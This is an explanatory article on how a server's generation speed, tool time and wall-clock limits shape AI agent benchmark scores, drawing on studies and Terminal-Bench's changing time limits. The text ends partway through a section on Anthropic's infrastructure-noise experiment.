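# Inference speed and wall-clock time limits in AI agent evaluations

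## What sets the speed at which an AI agent works?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, each time running the commands the model writes and returning the results. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents by giving them a task, such as repairing software, and grading what they produce. Most of these tests stop the agent at some limit. When the limit is on elapsed time, the grade depends partly on how fast a server delivers the model's text, which can vary severalfold for the same model.

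An agent can work more slowly when its server is busy. *Late but Valuable* (2026), which considers a laboratory where instruments and agents share one server, measured this effect for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor (GPU). As the load rose, the speed of each request fell from 39 to 18 tokens per second. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three-quarters of an English word. The study estimates that about 1,500 tokens fit within a 45-second deadline on the quiet GPU and about 600 on the busy one. The median answer at high load took about 1,260 tokens, including reasoning, so an answer of that length would meet the deadline only on the quiet GPU. The estimate is rough and covers one model on one GPU, but the measured results are consistent with it. With 56 requests, answers took 87.4 seconds on average, and only 1.4%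 were both valid and on time.

### The parts of one step

An AI agent works in many repeated steps, each made up of one call to the model and the tool use that follows it. The scaffold, the software that runs this loop, sends the model its context, which consists of the task, what the model has written so far and the output of earlier commands. The model writes some reasoning and then a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the run hits a limit.

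Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time of a run as a sum over its steps, each step being generation time plus tool time, the time spent running the agent's commands. To see what the server contributes, it helps to split the generation term further:

time for one step = queue + prefill + (output tokens ÷ generation speed) + tool time

The queue is the wait until the server has room for the request. During prefill, the server processes the prompt and stores intermediate results that it will need for every token of the reply. It can process many prompt tokens in parallel because they are all known in advance. Queue and prefill together make up most of the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. In the laboratory case, this delay accounted for another 7.4 seconds under load. During decode, the model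 then writes the reply one token at a time, at the generation speed.

The part that takes the most time varies greatly between tasks. When the agent trains a machine-learning model, the training run takes most of the time, and as Ma and colleagues point out, the number of steps that fit into a fixed period then depends almost entirely on the tools. In a text game that responds instantly, generation takes nearly all the time.

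Prefill is easy to overlook because providers advertise decode speeds. The developer Easel ran one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on several hosts for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. A local Nvidia machine had the fastest decoding and the slowest prefill. With 50,000 to 150,000 tokens of context at each step, its median run took about twice as long as on a commercial service that decoded more slowly. These are one person's measurements, but the mechanism is general, because an agent's context grows with every command it runs, while a single reply may be only a few hundred tokens. Servers can reduce prefill time by storing the results of the previous step and processing only what is new, provided the next request reaches a machine that still holds them.

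### Why the same model runs at different speeds

Decoding is serial because each token depends on all the tokens before it. The server cannot write the hundredth word of a sentence while the ninety-ninth is still open. And for every token the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from memory. (Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, which helps.) The arithmetic on those weights is quick by comparison, so for a single user the ceiling on generation speed is roughly

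tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An A6000 reads its memory at 768 gigabytes per second. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, so the GPU can generate at most 48 tokens per second. *Late but Valuable* measured 39 tokens per second on the quiet GPU, which is not far below that limit.

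Most of what a provider can change affects one of the formula's two quantities, memory bandwidth and the number of bytes to move. Bandwidth depends on the type of chip. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor and puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside the computing cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second (Cerebras, 2026). Lower numerical precision reduces the number of bytes. A server that stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen has a quarter as many bytes to move, but the rounding may alter the model's answers.

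Adding ordinary GPUs speeds up a model for a single user much less than one might expect. A provider can split the model so that each GPU reads only its own share of the weights, but the GPUs must then exchange results at every layer before any of them can continue. Each added chip reduces the work per chip but increases the time spent on these exchanges. Cerebras, which has an obvious interest in the argument, says that past some point more hardware makes the model slower. More chips do let a provider serve more users at once.

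Once the processor has fetched a weight, it can use it for every request in a batch, so serving many users together greatly raises total output at little extra cost. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the total output speed of the same Qwen3-8B weights on the same 256 questions. With a basic library, the total was 24 tokens per second when requests were served one at a time and 654 when they were served in batches of 32. With vLLM, a specialised serving engine, it was 13,392. In the batches of 32, each request received about 20 tokens per second, slightly less than a request served alone. With vLLM, at most 256 requests ran at once, so each received an average of at least 52 tokens per second, which means that better software also raised the speed of individual requests. The comparison is between whole set-ups and does not isolate which feature made the difference.

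A provider therefore chooses how to balance total output against speed per user, and providers with identical hardware can choose differently. To account for this, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5.2* measures how each GPU's total output changes as more requests share it, then compares the GPUs at a fixed 50 tokens per second per user.

Speculative decoding can let a large model produce more than one token per pass. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. When implemented exactly, this doesn't change the large model's output distribution. The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens, so predictable text is generated faster than unusual text.

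These choices can make the same model run at very different speeds. Many companies serve GLM-5.3 because its weights are public. *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers 28 endpoints. The fastest needed 5.6 minutes of generation for an average task in the firm's test suite, and the slowest needed 26.7 minutes, 4.8 times as long. The wait for the first token of the actual answer ranged from 13.7 to 111 seconds. The fastest endpoint is a premium service that stores the model's weights in four bits. The same provider's ordinary four-bit endpoint took 11.3 minutes, at less than a quarter of the price per task. One of the next-fastest endpoints failed 18.9% of requests, and an agent has to retry each failed request.

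None of these figures is stable, because load changes by the hour and providers alter their systems without notice. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly agents operate a computer, warns that its reported times reflect conditions on the providers' services during testing. Running tasks in parallel adds load of its own, which can lengthen tool time as well as generation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that a server must have enough capacity for all the tasks run in parallel, and that these tasks share network bandwidth, which slows the downloads nearly every task needs.

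### Speeds on sale in 2026

At standard service, the leading models wrote around 50 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52, both at their maximum reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis starts timing when the first piece of the reply arrives, so queueing and prefill add to the total time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell a faster tier of the same models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second on Claude Opus 5.5 and two older models, and Anthropic says there is "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The gain is mainly in decoding, not in time to first token, so an agent that reads a long context and writes short commands should speed up by less than 2.5 times. OpenAI also advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for its *Fast mode*, which costs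 twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An evaluator who starts hundreds of runs together may well request more than the two services allow, and the services handle this differently. If traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at standard speed, which only a field in the response records. Anthropic normally returns an error, and the scaffold then has to wait and retry or fall back to standard speed itself. Either way, a set of runs that was meant to have a single speed can end up with a mix of fast and standard speeds.

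Special-purpose chips give much larger speedups. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. It began as a preview for selected customers, and OpenAI has since opened an Ultrafast mode to all users of GPT-6 Astra. Cerebras, the hardware vendor, says the fast version of Sol has the same weights, precision and reasoning settings as the ordinary one.

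Decoding was 14 times faster, but whole tasks sped up by less. Cerebras reports that the fast version finished a sample of professional work, including legal, financial and engineering documents, 5.6 times faster at matched quality, and hard exam questions 6.9 times faster. Faster decoding does not shorten the rest of each step, which includes the time spent running tools. If both versions wrote the same amount of text and nothing else changed, a 5.6-fold gain from 14-fold faster decoding implies that decoding took about 88% of the original time.

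A faster offering may also be a different model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (February 2026) presented a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, also on Cerebras chips. OpenAI describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that it scores 58.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 77.3% for the larger model. Because the two models differ in ability as well as speed, an evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of speed could instead compare Sol at two speeds, if Cerebras' description holds. Four-bit endpoints of open models use rounded versions of the original weights, so an evaluator would have to check whether the rounding matters for the task.

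### Where a test stops the agent

Speed affects a score only through the limit that ends the run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes the limits it can impose:

- **Time limit:** wall-clock time, as an ordinary clock shows it, from the start of the run.
- **Working-time limit:** wall-clock time minus waiting, such as retries after the provider refuses a request for exceeding its rate limit.
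- **Token budget:** the number of tokens used, by default input and output together, or output alone if the evaluator prefers.
- **Step limit:** the number of calls to the model, which Inspect calls turns.
- **Message limit:** the number of messages in the conversation, including the results of commands.
- **Cost limit:** the price of the tokens in dollars.

Evaluators often combine these limits. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), for example, allowed each agent 250 steps and two hours per task, with no separate token budget. UK AISI also recommends a shorter time limit on individual commands, so that a command that hangs does not use up all the time for the task.

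When a run reaches a limit in Inspect, it ends early without an error and the scorer grades whatever is there. According to UK AISI, the grade is nearly always "incorrect". Terminal-Bench also runs its grading code after the agent stops, so an agent that has already repaired the program can still pass if it is stopped while checking its work. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* applied a harsher rule and counted every run over two hours as unresolved.

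*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that timeouts, runs stopped by their time limit, made up more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and up to about 68% with some scaffolds. Some of those agents would have failed with any amount of time, so the share is an upper bound on the failures that faster serving could have prevented.

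## How does generation speed turn into a pass or a fail when time is capped?

A faster server lets an agent take more steps before the time limit ends the run, though it doesn't make the model better at the task. Whether the extra speed changes the grade depends on how much of each step the server can speed up and how close the agent was to finishing when time ran out.

### How many steps fit under a limit

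A run lasts as long as all its steps together. If the steps are alike, and the time to first token stands for both queue and prefill, the number that fits under a limit is

steps = time limit ÷ (time to first token + output tokens per step ÷ generation speed + tool time per step)

rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose a task has a 900-second limit, and each step includes 2 seconds to first token and 10 seconds of tool time. An agent that writes 600 tokens per step at 60 tokens per second spends another 10 seconds writing, so each step takes 22 seconds and the agent can complete 40 steps. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds and for an agent that writes much more reasoning before each command.

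| Generation speed (tokens per second) | Steps of 600 tokens | Steps of 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 8 |
| 120 | 52 | 14 |
| 300 | 64 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 75 | 75 |

Suppose an agent attempts a task twice with the same model, doing the same work in 45 of the short steps each time. At 60 tokens per second, it would need 990 seconds, so it runs out of time and fails. At 120 tokens per second, it needs 765 seconds and passes with more than two minutes to spare.

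An agent that takes 45 steps in 900 seconds has 20 seconds per step. Waiting for the first token and running tools take 12 of those seconds, which leaves 8 seconds to write 600 tokens. The agent must therefore generate at least 75 tokens per second to finish in time. The leading models are slower than that on standard service but can be much faster on the fast tiers, so the evaluator's choice of tier alone could determine whether the agent passes or fails.

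At 6,000 tokens per step, the same 45 steps would require 750 tokens per second, the top speed OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips. Generation speed matters much more for an agent that writes long steps. Going from 20 to 300 tokens per second triples the number of short steps that fit within the time limit and multiplies the number of long ones by 14. Longer reasoning may reduce the number of steps the agent needs, which would make the difference between the two columns smaller than it looks.

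Steps in a real run vary in length. One command might list a directory, while the next runs a test suite for four minutes. The calculation still works with averages over the whole run, but those averages have to be measured.

An agent's run time has several parts, so the number of tokens it writes can be a poor guide to how long it takes. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models answering directly, without tools, with the same models working through a scaffold. Its wall-clock times include tool execution and scheduling as well as the model's own work. On AIME mathematics competition problems, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24.6% fewer output tokens per attempt with the OpenCode scaffold than without one, but took 49.6% longer. Gemma-4-31B showed the opposite pattern with the ZeroClaw scaffold on a set of graduate-level science questions, writing more tokens in less time. A time limit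 and a token budget could therefore favour different scaffolds for the same model.

### From steps to a success rate

The same agent may need 30 steps for a task on one attempt and 60 on the next, so a test really measures a rate. Define the solving time of a run as the wall-clock time at which it would reach a passing result if nothing stopped it. For a run that would never get there, the solving time is infinite. Then

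success rate = share of runs whose solving time is no longer than the time limit

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent with short steps attempts a task ten times. Given enough time, eight runs would solve it, after 12, 18, 25, 31, 38, 45, 58 and 70 steps, and two never would. Under the 900-second limit, the agent would pass 20% of its runs at 20 tokens per second, 50% at 60, 60% at 120 and 70% at 300. Faster generation could raise the pass rate to at most 80%, because two runs would fail at any speed.

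A change in generation speed affects a run's result only if it moves the solving time across the limit. Going from 60 to 120 tokens per second changes only the 45-step run from a fail to a pass. If the limit were an hour, the agent would pass all eight solvable runs even at 20 tokens per second, so a faster server would not raise the score. Speed therefore affects the score most when many solving times are close to the limit.

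The solving time also depends on the grading rule. If the agent has to submit an answer, the time it spends checking its work before submitting also counts, and the run can fail with a correct solution already on disk if time runs out.

### Why tool time limits the gain

In the table, both kinds of agent approach the same ceiling of 75 steps. Even if writing took no time at all, each step would still need 12 seconds for the first token and the tools. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, which states that speeding up one part of a process can never save more than the time that part takes:

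overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time unaffected + share affected ÷ speed-up of that part)

At 60 tokens per second, generating 600 tokens takes 10 seconds of a 22-second step. Doubling the generation speed would make the step 1.29 times faster, and instant generation would make it 1.83 times faster. With 6,000 tokens per step, generation takes 100 of 112 seconds, and instant generation would make the step 9.3 times faster.

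To know how much speed matters in a given test, then, one has to know how the agents spend their time.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this for five language models. They gave agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold, with a time limit of 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The agents' machine held several specialist models from published research, and the agents had to find a suitable one and write the code to run it. The experimenters also varied how much they told the agent about the specialist model, how the agent reasoned, and how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer. They collected 18,240 runs in total.

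For all five models, running commands took more time than generating text. The first three numeric columns in the table are medians from the study. The last two come from applying Amdahl's law to the tool shares. They cover everything the server does, because Wiedmann and colleagues counted all the time before a model's response as generation time.

| Model | Tokens per second | Steps per minute | Tool time | Speed-up from a server twice as fast | Largest possible speed-up |
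|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 127 | 7.2 | 70% | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83 | 6.0 | 59% | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 70 | 6.1 | 55% | 1.29 | 1.82 |
| Step-3.7-Flash | 94 | 6.0 | 54% | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 3.6 | 73% | 1.16 | 1.37 |

The smallest Qwen model generated text 81% faster than the largest but took only 18% more steps per minute. The medians imply that both models spent about 5.5 seconds of each step running commands, time that faster generation could not shorten.

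A faster server could have sped up these agents by a factor of at most 1.85, so it would have helped them less than doubling the time limit, which also doubles the time available for tools. The change in results when the limit rose from 5 to 10 minutes is therefore a rough upper bound on what faster serving could have done on these tasks. Agents that write more text between commands, or whose commands finish immediately, could gain more from faster serving.

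### What more time did to the scores

In the main experiment, which used only the three Qwen models, 19.3% of runs hit the time limit before the agent submitted an answer. Agents finished 95.3% of runs on a set of astronomy questions, where the average run lasted about three minutes, and 61.7% on RNA folding, where the average was about eight minutes.

Wiedmann and colleagues repeated each combination of settings five times, so their results show how much the time varies under the same settings. On RNA folding, the agent finished on some attempts and ran out of time on others in 72% of the combinations. For most settings, a single run therefore doesn't reliably show whether the agent can finish that task in time.

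More time let more runs finish at every model size, but the answers were not always better. The study scored finished runs by how much of the gap they closed between the language model working alone and the specialist model, with 1 meaning the agent matched the specialist. When the limit went from 5 to 20 minutes, the average score rose by 0.025 for the largest Qwen model but fell by 0.030 for the middle one and 0.067 for the smallest. Agents told how to load and call the specialist model gained 0.045, whereas agents given no extra information gained nothing. On the galaxy task, agents given a complete recipe reproduced the specialist's result in every finished run at all three limits, so extra time could not improve their answers.

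Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps an agent only if it knows what to do or is capable enough to work it out. Otherwise, it may carry on with a bad approach until it submits something.

The scores may have fallen because late answers were worse than early ones, not because extra time spoiled answers that would otherwise have been good. The prompts that the study prints do not mention a time limit. If the agents did not learn of it in some other way, a run with a 20-minute limit should look just like one with a 5-minute limit for the first five minutes. The longer limit could then change the average only by letting slower runs finish.

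The study's checks give this some support. When the comparison included only settings with at least one finished run at every limit, the smallest model's drop shrank from 0.067 to 0.045. When it required at least three, the drop disappeared. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that part of the drop is a selection effect.

These score changes also leave out the most direct effect of time, because unfinished runs were not scored. Most agent tests count such runs as failures, and a test that did so would have shown a larger benefit from the longer limits.

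Claude Sonnet 5 behaved differently from the Qwen models. The time limit affected Sonnet more than any other setting on all three tasks where the study measures this effect. The difference in Sonnet's average score between the best and worst limit was 1.6 to 1.9 times the spread among repeated runs, compared with 0.07 to 0.5 times for the largest Qwen model. Dividing by the spread makes a consistent model look more sensitive to every setting, but that can't explain why the time limit had the largest effect on Sonnet, because the differences for all settings are divided by the same spread.

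Wiedmann and colleagues rule out faster text generation as the reason Sonnet got more out of each extra minute, but they do not establish what the reason is. Sonnet took the fewest steps per minute of the five models and spent the largest share of its time running code. It was the model most affected by the time limit, yet it had the least to gain from a faster server because nearly three-quarters of its time went to tools. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a model's sensitivity to the time limit alone whether serving speed has distorted its score.

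### When a faster model beats a better one

Tool time can also change how models compare. A small model usually writes faster than a large one on the same hardware, so it can complete more steps before the limit, though each step may be worse. Suppose the small model needs 1 second to write a step and the large one needs 4. The small model completes four times as many steps if the tools respond instantly, but only about 6% more if every command takes 50 seconds.

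Ma and colleagues tested this with text adventure games, setting the delay after each action to zero or roughly 2, 10 or 50 seconds. They compared six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on fixed hardware and after the same fine-tuning. With no delay and a time limit between 50 and 120 seconds, the model with 8 billion parameters scored best in the game *Detective*, ahead of those with 14 and 32 billion. With the 50-second delay, all the models took a similar number of actions, and the largest scored best in all four games.

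So changing only how long the game took to respond altered the order of the models, even though their abilities and generation speeds stayed the same. But speed was not enough for the three smallest models, which were the fastest yet stayed behind the larger ones at every delay.

These games suit a fast model unusually well, because the score builds up over many actions and a poor move often does little harm. In a software repair task with one correct fix, four times as many mediocre attempts may help less. But the same mechanism applies to any time-limited comparison between models of different speeds. Moving the tests to a slower machine lengthens tool time for every model, which favours models that take fewer and better steps.

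### A 300-second deadline in practice

Runs of the number puzzle 2048 show how abruptly a deadline can take effect. An agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-27B played the same 100 games under several limits on the number of rounds, each with and without a 300-second deadline. A game that missed the deadline scored zero.

| Limit on rounds | Average time without deadline | Score without deadline | Score with deadline | Games timed out |
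|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 128 s | 315.16 | 270.76 | 0% |
| 54 | 221 s | 603.72 | 602.96 | 0% |
| 72 | 322 s | 912.52 | 96.60 | 82% |
| 108 | 465 s | 1102.24 | 124.84 | 85% |

At 54 rounds the deadline made no difference. At 72 rounds the average game took slightly longer than 300 seconds, and the deadline removed almost nine-tenths of the score. Without a deadline, the agent did best when it could play 108 rounds. With one, it did best at 54. (The gap at 36 rounds, where no game timed out, suggests that differences of 40 points or so can arise by chance.)

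The solving times explain the sudden drop. With 108 rounds and no deadline, 92% of games took longer than 300 seconds, but only 9% took longer than 600. If every game had run twice as fast, about 91% would have met the 300-second deadline instead of 8%. A faster server alone might not halve the times, since they also include queueing and the game itself. But speed matters most in cases like this, where nearly all the runs finish within a factor of two of the limit.

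The grading rule made the loss much worse. Playing 54 rounds took 221 seconds on average and earned about 600 points, so most of the games that timed out had probably earned a good score before the timeout. Grading the position at 300 seconds would have shown a much smaller effect.

The same deadline had little effect on scores where runs were short. Maze tasks took less than a minute on average and no run timed out. With 108 rounds, the agent solved every maze with or without the deadline. In LightsOut, a puzzle where the agent must switch off a grid of lights, 17% of runs timed out at 108 rounds and the average score fell from 0.876 to 0.820.

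### When solved and unsolved runs end

The games of 2048 are an extreme case because most of them ended close to the deadline. On coding tasks, successful runs may mostly end well before it. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* reports that a small model tends to finish the tasks it can solve within the study's timeout. To save money, it proposes having a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, try each task first. If the small model fails or runs out of time, the larger GLM-4.7 starts the task from scratch.

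According to the study, this arrangement used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than running the large model on everything and resolved as many tasks. A system that chose between the models using people's estimates of each task's difficulty saved 17.9%, only slightly more. The time a run has already taken seems to give much of the same information as those estimates.

The time limit may have lowered the small model's own success rate even if the combined success rate stayed the same. The large model attempts every task the limit cuts short, so it can solve the ones the small model would have solved with more time.

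Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of tokens. When Gemma used the OpenClaw scaffold on a set of very hard exam questions, the longest 10% of attempts used 62.2% of all output tokens and produced no correct answers. In hindsight, those attempts could have been stopped early without losing any correct answers, but Zhou and colleagues note that the totals do not show when a failure becomes predictable.

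If long runs usually fail, a time limit mostly stops agents that were not going to succeed, and faster serving would help few of them pass. This would be true for the average task but might not be for the hardest ones. The cascade study found that small models were competitive on easy tasks and fell behind mainly on hard ones, which would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. These hard tasks probably also take an agent more steps. If so, the successes close to the limit are concentrated among them, and a small change in the overall score could hide a large change on the tasks that best separate strong models from weak ones.

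Slow models can also be excluded from the results. The cascade study left the DeepSeek models out of its main comparison of 36 models because they took so long per task in pilot runs that a full evaluation was impractical.

### Re-scoring finished runs

An evaluator who has recorded when each run ended can estimate the effect of a shorter limit without rerunning anything. Runs that passed within the new limit still count as passes, and all others count as failures. Repeating this for many limits gives a curve of success against time. Similarly, the cascade study ran each model once per task with a two-hour limit and then simulated the two-model system from the records.

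An evaluator can use the same records to estimate the effect of a slower server by holding each step's tool time and token count fixed, recalculating the generation time at the lower speed, and checking which runs would still have finished in time. Estimates for a faster server or a longer limit are less reliable, because the records can't show whether a run that timed out at two hours would have passed with more time.

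Re-scoring also assumes that the agent would have done the same things under the new limit. That is reasonable if the agent never knew about the limit. But an agent that knows it has 10 minutes instead of 60 might train a smaller model, skip the full test suite, or submit a rough answer early and improve it afterwards, and so score higher than it does in the re-scored runs. It might also rush, make more mistakes and score lower.

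The 2048 games show how large the error could be. Re-scoring the 108-round games at 300 seconds would fail 92% of them, but when the same agent had to stop after 54 rounds, it met the deadline in every game and averaged 603 points.

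## What happened when Terminal-Bench changed its time limits?

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have changed its time limits several times since its first release in May 2025. Epoch AI describes each task as consisting of a written instruction, a Docker container (an isolated software environment in which the agent works) and a test script. The tasks range from configuring a web server to training a text classifier. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a copy of the benchmark that runs in Inspect, an agent passes a task only if every test succeeds, and leaderboard entries usually average five runs of each task.

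| Version | Released | Tasks | Time limit for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (core set) | May 2025 | 80 | 5 minutes for most tasks |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Set separately for each task |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | As in 2.0, with changes to four tasks |
| 3.0 | 2026 | 74 | Stated to the agent |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 8 fewer than before | 8 hours for every task |

The tasks changed along with the limits, so comparing scores between versions doesn't isolate the effect of time. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, passed 78.4% of tasks on version 2.1 and 20.8% on version 3.0, which has much harder tasks. Cases where someone ran the same tasks under different limits are better evidence.

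### Thirty minutes instead of five

In early September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results for its coding agent, OB-1, that seemed to put it at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The maintainers then noticed that OpenBlock had given the agent 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks allowed 5 minutes, so the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, left 2 unchanged and shortened 3, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The maintainers withdrew the score, though they believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits, and by 10 September OB-1 was back in first place.

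An agent that needs 22 seconds per step, like the earlier example at 60 tokens per second, can take 13 steps in 5 minutes and 81 in 30 minutes. According to OpenBlock (2025), OB-1 had three models from two companies take turns proposing the next step, and a task counted as complete only when one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, approved the result. The agent's speed therefore depended on both companies' servers, and it needed time for the approval as well as the work.

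OpenBlock's *Research & Insights* lists a score of 59.0% for the run announced on 1 September, which, judging by its date, is the one with 30-minute limits. The maintainers' notice did not include the new score, but other leaderboard entries indicate its approximate range. Terminal-Bench (2025) had announced a top score of 52% for the agent Warp in June, which OB-1 must have beaten to return to first place. On 25 September, the company Factory claimed first place for its agent Droid with 58.75%, so OB-1's new score was presumably lower.

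If so, the correct limits lowered OB-1's score by between a fraction of a point and seven points, or fewer than six of the 80 tasks. Part of the difference may be chance, because OpenBlock says that alternating between models made the results more variable. The drop is modest for an agent that had only a sixth as much time on most tasks, which fits the earlier finding that agents tend to finish the tasks they can solve well before the limit. But a few points mattered on this leaderboard, because the withdrawn score would have kept OB-1 ahead of Droid.

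*Droid* (Singhal, Tchourakov and colleagues, 2025) calls the benchmark's time limits "aggressive" and says that making the agent faster was key to completing many tasks. Droid's developers told the model how long slow commands had taken, so that it could avoid repeating them, and replaced a search tool with a faster one. They also shortened the default time limit on individual commands, which improved average performance because the agent gave up sooner on commands that were making no progress.

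These changes reduced tool time but did not make the model generate text faster. Droid, which Factory sells, scored 58.8% with Claude Opus, while Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43.2% with Opus. The two agents also differ in their prompts and tools, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the work on speed.

### Limits set task by task

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, each task has its own time limits, one for the agent and one for the tests, according to *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), which used the benchmark to test teams of agents. Task contributors chose these limits, along with the memory and processors, based on what they had used themselves. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark with longer tasks, reports that most Terminal-Bench runs finish in under 20 minutes.

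Some of the contributors' estimates were too low. When Buchanan and colleagues audited version 2.0, they found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. In eight of those, the environment or its resources could prevent a correct solution from running reliably. Their repairs became version 2.1. When a task had too little of a resource, they generally raised the amount to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They decided against tuning the limits for each task because that would have required many repeated runs and more subjective choices, and because they wanted to keep the difficulty close to what the contributors intended.

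The reference solution is a finished script that runs without a language model. A limit of 1.5 times its running time guarantees that the necessary commands fit, but doesn't specifically allow for the time a model spends writing. If the script takes 10 minutes, a 15-minute limit leaves an agent 5 minutes for all its reasoning, its first attempts and any commands that fail. Whether that is enough could depend on how fast the server runs the model.

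The audit changed the time limits of only four tasks, and for three of them it also changed the instructions. The clearest case is the fourth, *crack-7z-hash*, in which the agent has to recover the password of an encrypted archive. Only its time and memory changed, and the pass rate across all agents rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. But the pass rate on *build-pov-ray* fell by 6.7 points although only its reference solution had changed, so much of the 11.7-point rise on *crack-7z-hash* could be chance.

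Overall scores rose by up to 12 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1, but little of this came from the changed time limits. The largest gains were on tasks whose tests had been rejecting correct solutions.

### Running the same tasks with 32 times the limit

Buchanan and colleagues also raised the time limits on version 2.1 in steps for some of the agents, up to 32 times the original, which turns a 15-minute limit into 8 hours. An agent could still choose to stop before the limit.

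Longer time limits greatly narrowed the gap between two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, a difference as large as those between some models. With the longest limits, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. In an earlier abstract, Buchanan and colleagues call the effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound". Codex mostly helps the model finish sooner, but someone who saw only the scores under the standard limits could easily have concluded that it helps the model solve harder problems.

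The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a faster server would have closed, because a longer limit leaves more time for tools as well as for inference, and the scores don't measure how each scaffold spent its time.

Under the standard limits, the share of failed runs that timed out also varied widely by scaffold, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to the 68% mentioned earlier with Claude Code, though each scaffold ran a different set of models. Among the agents with the lowest scores, timeouts outnumbered wrong answers. Three of the four that the study names, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, were hosted by Together.ai, so the number of timeouts depended partly on how fast Together.ai served them during the tests.

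Of the runs that timed out, 11.8% still passed, because the agent had already left a working solution. These figures exclude the about 27% of all runs that had no usable result because the infrastructure failed.

Almost all timeouts disappeared at the longest limits, except for the smallest models, though many tasks stayed unsolved. The smaller open models solved more tasks as the limit rose, but levelled off below the stronger ones. GLM 5.1 solved most of the tasks it was going to solve at much shorter limits than the other agents did, so it would compare better with them at a short limit than at a long one. A score at a single limit would not show either pattern.

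In a second comparison on version 2.0, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* ran 13 commercial models on every task, five times with the official limits and five times with no limits on memory or the agent's time. Removing the limits raised pass rates by roughly 5–10%. Because both limits were removed together, this figure is at most an indication of the effect of removing the time limit alone.

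The study also found that most developers followed the official limits when reporting their own scores, but the published scores for the Qwen models came from runs without them. The developers of the language model Motif 3 tested it on version 2.1 with a limit of two hours per task, or the task's own limit if that was longer (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Motif 3*). The maintainers had withdrawn OB-1's score for this kind of change, but the leaderboard's rules don't apply to scores that developers publish elsewhere. Differences between such scores and those on the leaderboard may therefore reflect the time limits as much as the models.

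### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processors

The machine that runs an agent's commands can also determine whether a run passes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment the company began after its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks.

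The cause was how strictly Anthropic enforced the memory and processor allowances. A container has a guaranteed amount of resources and a limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount specified for the task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's hosting service tolerated such spikes.

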